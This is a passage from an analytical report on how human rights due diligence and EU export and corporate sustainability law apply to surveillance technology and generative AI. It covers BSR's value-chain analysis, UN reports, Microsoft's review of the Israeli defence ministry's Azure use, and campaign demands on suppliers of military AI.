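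SIPRI found that authorities and exporters had made little use of Article 5 by October 2024, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Licensing of cyber-surveillance items in general is more active. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) counts 320 applications in 2024, of which 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Member states issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials that year, refusing about 4% of the cases they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 licences and 20 denials. The low refusal rate could mean that exporters do not apply when they expect a refusal, or that the authorities are lenient.

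The published figures do not show which it is. According to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*, Human Rights Watch complained that the Commission's 2024 reporting rules separate types of technology from destination countries, so readers cannot trace a particular export. PwC Deutschland's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission has since begun a comprehensive review of the regulation, with surveys, a public consultation and company interviews.

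### The EU due diligence directive

A general due diligence law could have covered the ordinary products that export control leaves out. BSR predicted that the coming EU law would probably require downstream due diligence. The law that followed is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. As amended to 18 March 2026, it mostly does not require downstream due diligence.

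The directive applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and the business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, that chain runs from design and raw materials to manufacture. Downstream, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product that a partner carries out for the company or on its behalf, such as a distributor shipping cameras for the manufacturer. It excludes what customers do with the product, such as a police force pointing those cameras at a demonstration.

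Once a state has authorised the export of a dual-use item or a weapon, the directive also excludes its distribution, transport and storage from the chain of activities it covers. An export licence therefore ends the company's duty under the directive for those activities, a result the UN Working Group had argued against. The Working Group had expected the directive to give victims in the arms sector a better route to remedy.

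A claimant could still argue for wider coverage. OHCHR counts design, marketing and licensing among a technology company's own activities, so they might also be its "own operations" under the directive. The directive's definition of stakeholders gives this argument some support because it includes people directly affected by a company's products. But lawmakers carefully left customers' use out of the chain, and it would be odd for them to let all of it back in this way.

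The 2026 amendments kept the basic duty, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026). They also left the definition of the chain unchanged, but reduced the number of companies covered. The directive now generally applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that turnover within the EU. A specialist spyware firm is unlikely to be close to that size. The amendments also removed the harmonised EU rules on civil liability, according to LexBlog, which leaves claims for damages to national law. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

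Little of this would apply to the face-matching firm in the earlier illustration. Suppose it is based in the EU, has 200 employees and sells to a foreign police force. Article 5 would apply only if the software's main purpose was covert surveillance, and SIPRI doubts that this describes a system that uses footage from cameras in plain view. If Article 5 did apply, the firm would have to notify the authorities if it knew the police meant to identify peaceful marchers and jail them, but it might not have to if it knew only that the force had a poor record. The due diligence directive would not apply to a firm of that size. If the firm sold to its own country's police instead, there would be no export to control. Neither EU law would entitle the arrested marchers to compensation from the firm in any of these cases.

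## Application to AI systems, 2023 to 2026

The hypothetical face-matching firm sold one product for one kind of task, but a school, a novelist and an intelligence agency may all use the same general AI model, often through an app built by a company other than the model's developer. B-Tech took up this problem in 2023. That November, after six months of research and consultation on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code, it published three papers. One applies the Guiding Principles to the technology, one classifies the risks, and one reviews what companies were already doing.

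### The 2023 papers on generative AI

B-Tech drew three main findings from this work, which it listed in UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023):

- States and companies should concentrate on harm to internationally agreed human rights.
- The Guiding Principles can help to build the several layers of governance needed for companies along the whole value chain.
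- Thorough due diligence by developers of advanced foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, will provide "an important basis for risk management" further down the chain.

The guidance assesses AI risks against agreed human rights, whereas many AI companies work from their own principles, such as fairness and transparency. The consultancy BSR found considerable disagreement over which principles to adopt and how to interpret them in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). Companies have less room to choose their own standards when they start from rights that states have already accepted.

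The emphasis on foundation model developers makes sense because every app built on a model may inherit its faults. The companies that build the apps can add filters and train the model further for their own purposes, but they didn't choose its original training data, and many are too small to run a serious safety programme. They rely on the developer to tell them what it found in testing, so they start without information about any risk the developer didn't look for.

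B-Tech's taxonomy of risks covers ten rights. In some of its examples, a person or a state misuses a model that works properly, as when a government monitors social media, a user makes sexual deepfakes of a real person, or a political group aims disinformation at a chosen audience. In others, the model malfunctions and presents something false as fact.

A more accurate model produces less false output, but it can make misuse worse because it is also better at finding a government's critics. To limit misuse, a company has to ask who will use the model and for what. To address false output, it has to ask whether anyone should rely on the model for the task at all. BSR gives the example of Air Canada, which a tribunal held liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount.

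### Responsibility along the value chain

BSR worked with B-Tech on the 2023 papers, and B-Tech commented on BSR's 2025 assessment. BSR interviewed people from every part of the industry and drew on unpublished assessments of particular products. Its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so any conclusion that suits large developers deserves extra scrutiny.

BSR divides the value chain into suppliers of training data, foundation model developers, "downstream developers" that build products on the models, "deployers" that make the products available to users, and users. In its fictional example, AI Lab X trains a general model, SoftCo uses it to build an app that turns recorded video calls into notes, and a drug company, Z Corp, buys the app for its staff. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI supplies data, trains models, builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public,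 so unlike AI Lab X, it cannot argue that it is far removed from users.

BSR then applies the categories of the Guiding Principles:

- Deployers and users are the most likely to *cause* harm through generative AI.
- A downstream developer may *contribute*. BSR's example is an image app with no safeguard against nude pictures of real people, a misuse that the developer could easily have foreseen.
- Foundation model developers and data suppliers are less likely to cause harm on their own, but they will generally be at least *directly linked* to it, and they contribute if they enable or encourage it. When a product repeats racial stereotypes, for instance, the data, the training and the app's design may all have played a part.

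BSR makes an exception for apps that "undress" people in photographs, treating the developer as a likely cause of harm because the app violates privacy and dignity even when people use it as intended. This fits poorly with BSR's definition, under which a company causes harm only if its actions alone are enough. With these apps, someone still has to upload the photograph. The label makes little practical difference, since the developer owes a remedy either way.

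To extend BSR's example, suppose managers at Z Corp search the meeting notes for talk of a union and dismiss the employees involved. Z Corp has caused the harm. SoftCo has contributed to it if it advertised the search function as a way to spot troublemakers, or knew of the risk and ignored it. If SoftCo restricted the function and acted on complaints, it is probably only linked to the harm. AI Lab X, which may never have heard of Z Corp, is probably only linked too, unless it had good reason to expect this use of SoftCo's app and did nothing.

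As in Ruggie's test, a company's position depends largely on what it could foresee and how good its safeguards were. If every company in a long chain took reasonable care and the user is anonymous, the injured person may be unable to find anyone who owes a remedy. BSR wants one company to act as the point of contact for remedy so that the others cannot blame one another, but that helps only when at least one of them owes a remedy.

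### A model with no single intended use

A foundation model developer cannot list all the uses of its model in advance, and a safeguard that suits one use may interfere with another. BSR gives the example of the phrase "I will kill you", which a chatbot for children should never produce but a fiction-writing tool may need. Similarly, a model that blocks all toxic language may be of little use to hate speech moderators. BSR concluded that comprehensive risk mitigation at the foundation model level "may not be possible or appropriate".

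BSR's conclusion is sound for harms that depend on context, though it is also convenient for large developers. It is much weaker for material such as sexual images of children, which no app has a legitimate reason to generate, so the developer has little excuse for leaving the problem to the companies that build on its model. With that limit, BSR's view is compatible with B-Tech's 2023 finding, because the developer's due diligence can be the basis for everyone else's without replacing it.

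Since the developer cannot examine each use, it must rely more on controlling access and passing on information. BSR recommended that the developer publish the model's purpose, test results and known risks, write instructions for building on it safely, and consider making those instructions a condition of the contract. Checks on customers should go beyond sanctions lists and cover much the same topics as the US State Department's guidance on surveillance products. The developer should also maintain a way for app builders to send it reports. But developers and app builders have no commercial need to talk to each other after the sale, and BSR found that developers often cannot monitor use.

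This difficulty is greatest with open models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards and release the altered version, and the original developer can do almost nothing about it because it has no user accounts to close or updates to withhold. Nearly all its leverage comes from deciding how to release the model, so BSR suggested releasing models in phases and screening who gets them. Openness also benefits human rights because outside researchers can inspect the model and find faults that its developer missed.

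### UN reports on sellers and buyers, 2025 and 2026

OHCHR prepared a report on AI companies for the UN Human Rights Council's 59th session in 2025. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*, OHCHR asked states to require due diligence throughout an AI system's life, and asked companies to set up complaints procedures and engage with the people affected. It also raised the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI, and urged investors to favour companies that respect human rights. Most of this extends OHCHR's 2022 advice for technology companies to AI.

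*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), which the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights submitted to the same session, concerns states and companies that buy AI systems but do not develop them. These buyers have their own responsibilities, so a ministry cannot leave human rights to its supplier. It can also use the purchase as leverage. Chile, for example, uses its standard tender documents to ask suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, extra data protection and an analysis of bias.

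In practice, the supplier often has more power than the buyer. Only a few large companies develop AI, buyers can become locked in to one of them, and officials have little time or expertise to question a vendor's claims. The Working Group also heard that defence and intelligence agencies deploy AI with little or no transparency. Overall, it found that states are largely buying and using AI "without adequate safeguards", a finding the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*.

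The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights considered some AI systems fundamentally incompatible with human rights, but found no absolute limits in current legislation. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems but lets companies export them outside the EU. The Act requires some deployers of other systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but does not clearly define what result would oblige them to stop. The Working Group focused on AI for specific tasks, so its findings are less useful for general models, for which responsibility is hardest to assign.

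It also favoured shifting the burden of proof to AI providers, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). Someone who lost a benefit because of an automated decision would then not have to show how the system went wrong, which is nearly impossible to do without access to it.

In its report of 18 June 2026 on states' own due diligence, OHCHR came closer to defining when an AI system should not be used. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a state that cannot effectively mitigate a system's risks should refrain from deploying it or prohibit that use. The areas of concern are law enforcement, migration and border control, welfare administration and military applications.

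An agency that wants an AI system is badly placed to judge whether the safeguards are effective. OHCHR recommended independent audits, public registers of the AI systems that governments use, and a right to contest decisions. It also asked states to remove legal barriers such as excessive claims of trade secrecy, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The recommendations are for states, but they also matter to sellers, because a supplier can hardly argue that a contract clause makes a sale acceptable if the police force buying the system should not be using it at all.

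### Due diligence that comes too late

On 8 July 2026, OHCHR and three partner organisations held a panel in Geneva on the B-Tech toolkit, which is meant to bring human rights into every stage of AI development. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board*, the main complaint was that human rights usually come up only after a system is in use and has done harm. Panellists added that most AI products in African, Asian and Latin American markets come from elsewhere, and that companies treat due diligence as a compliance exercise and finish it before the product arrives. Such a check happens after the design is settled but before the company can take account of the country where people will use the product.

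The Guiding Principles already call for early assessment and for reassessment before a company enters a new market, so the complaint is about how they are applied. At the panel, the OECD similarly said that companies have the framework they need and that the problem is inconsistent implementation and enforcement.

Pria Chetty, the executive director of Research ICT Africa, proposed writing human rights obligations into the technical and performance specifications that product teams already produce. Engineers who may never read a UN paper would then see those obligations. The approach should work well for something measurable, such as the error rate in a particular language. A specification is less useful for predicting whether a ministry will use the product against its critics, so the company would still have to investigate its customers. B-Tech is also working on a guide to due diligence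 for individual products.

### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Microsoft's dealings with the Israel Ministry of Defense show how hard it can be to investigate a customer. The company supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. After media reports and employees' concerns about the war in Gaza, it conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

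In early August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into an Israeli military surveillance agency's use of Azure, according to *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report in Dawn. The Guardian's sources said the military was storing phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use, and on 15 August the company opened a new review with the law firm Covington & Burling.

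On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. According to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*, the Associated Press described the finding more strongly, reporting that the review had determined that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

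Smith said that Microsoft had not opened the ministry's files, because it promises customers privacy, and that The Guardian had sources with information the company could not obtain. That promise protects newspapers and hospitals as well as armies, but it prevents Microsoft from enforcing its ban on mass surveillance by looking at customers' data. Microsoft could still examine its own financial statements, internal documents and emails, where it found the evidence in September. It had also examined documents before May, and it attributes the different result to The Guardian's allegations being new and more precise.

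Microsoft may have contributed to the surveillance, and owe a share of the remedy, if it should have known earlier. Otherwise, it was probably only linked to the surveillance. The public facts do not establish which is true, though a military customer in an armed conflict was an obvious candidate for closer checks from the start. Smith's message to staff mentions no remedy for the people whose calls were stored.

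Microsoft had leverage because the services ran on its own cloud, so it could switch some off and keep others running. The US State Department identified this advantage of cloud access in 2020. But the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts from The Guardian in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft's decision ended its own part in the surveillance but did not necessarily end the surveillance. The unit would have found it much harder to get around a shared refusal by the large cloud companies.

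The protest group No Azure for Apartheid welcomed the decision but objected that it covered only a small subset of services to a single unit and left most of the military contract intact, according to TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*. A partial withdrawal can be consistent with the Guiding Principles if the remaining services have no part in the abuse. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel, which Smith said would continue, may well meet this condition, but the argument does not cover services that nobody has checked.

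The company's treatment of employees who criticized it is harder to defend. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests. Yet employees' concerns had helped prompt the first review.

### Demands on suppliers of military AI

In 2026 two campaign groups, Privacy International and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, asked companies to go further than withdrawing individual services. The groups investigated how technology companies have become military suppliers. PAX's *When algorithms go to war* cites a $9 billion cloud contract that the Pentagon awarded to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022.

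Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), delivered on 17 June, takes the Guiding Principles as the framework for what companies should do:

- They should stop developing, selling or servicing autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control.
- They should stop supplying AI for the use of force until international rules and effective safeguards exist. For states, Privacy International wants a moratorium that includes systems that only support human decisions.
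- They should carry out due diligence on all their military work.
- Their licences and terms of use for military and government customers should include binding data protection rules that also cover civilians.

The last two demands apply established parts of the Guiding Principles to a new product. The call for a general halt goes further, because under the Principles a company normally judges case by case. Privacy International in effect holds that no supplier can make AI for the use of force safe enough under present rules. OHCHR's advice that states should refrain where they cannot mitigate the risk partly supports this view, but a supplier could reply that whether the risk can be mitigated depends on whether the system picks targets or warns of civilians nearby.

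A company that sets limits on its own may lose the customer without changing what the customer does. According to PAX, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic from a generative AI programme after the company demanded that the military not use its models for internal surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Alphabet, OpenAI and SpaceX have contracts under the programme. PAX also noted reports that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. PAX wants states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and asks investors to demand guarantees from the companies they finance.
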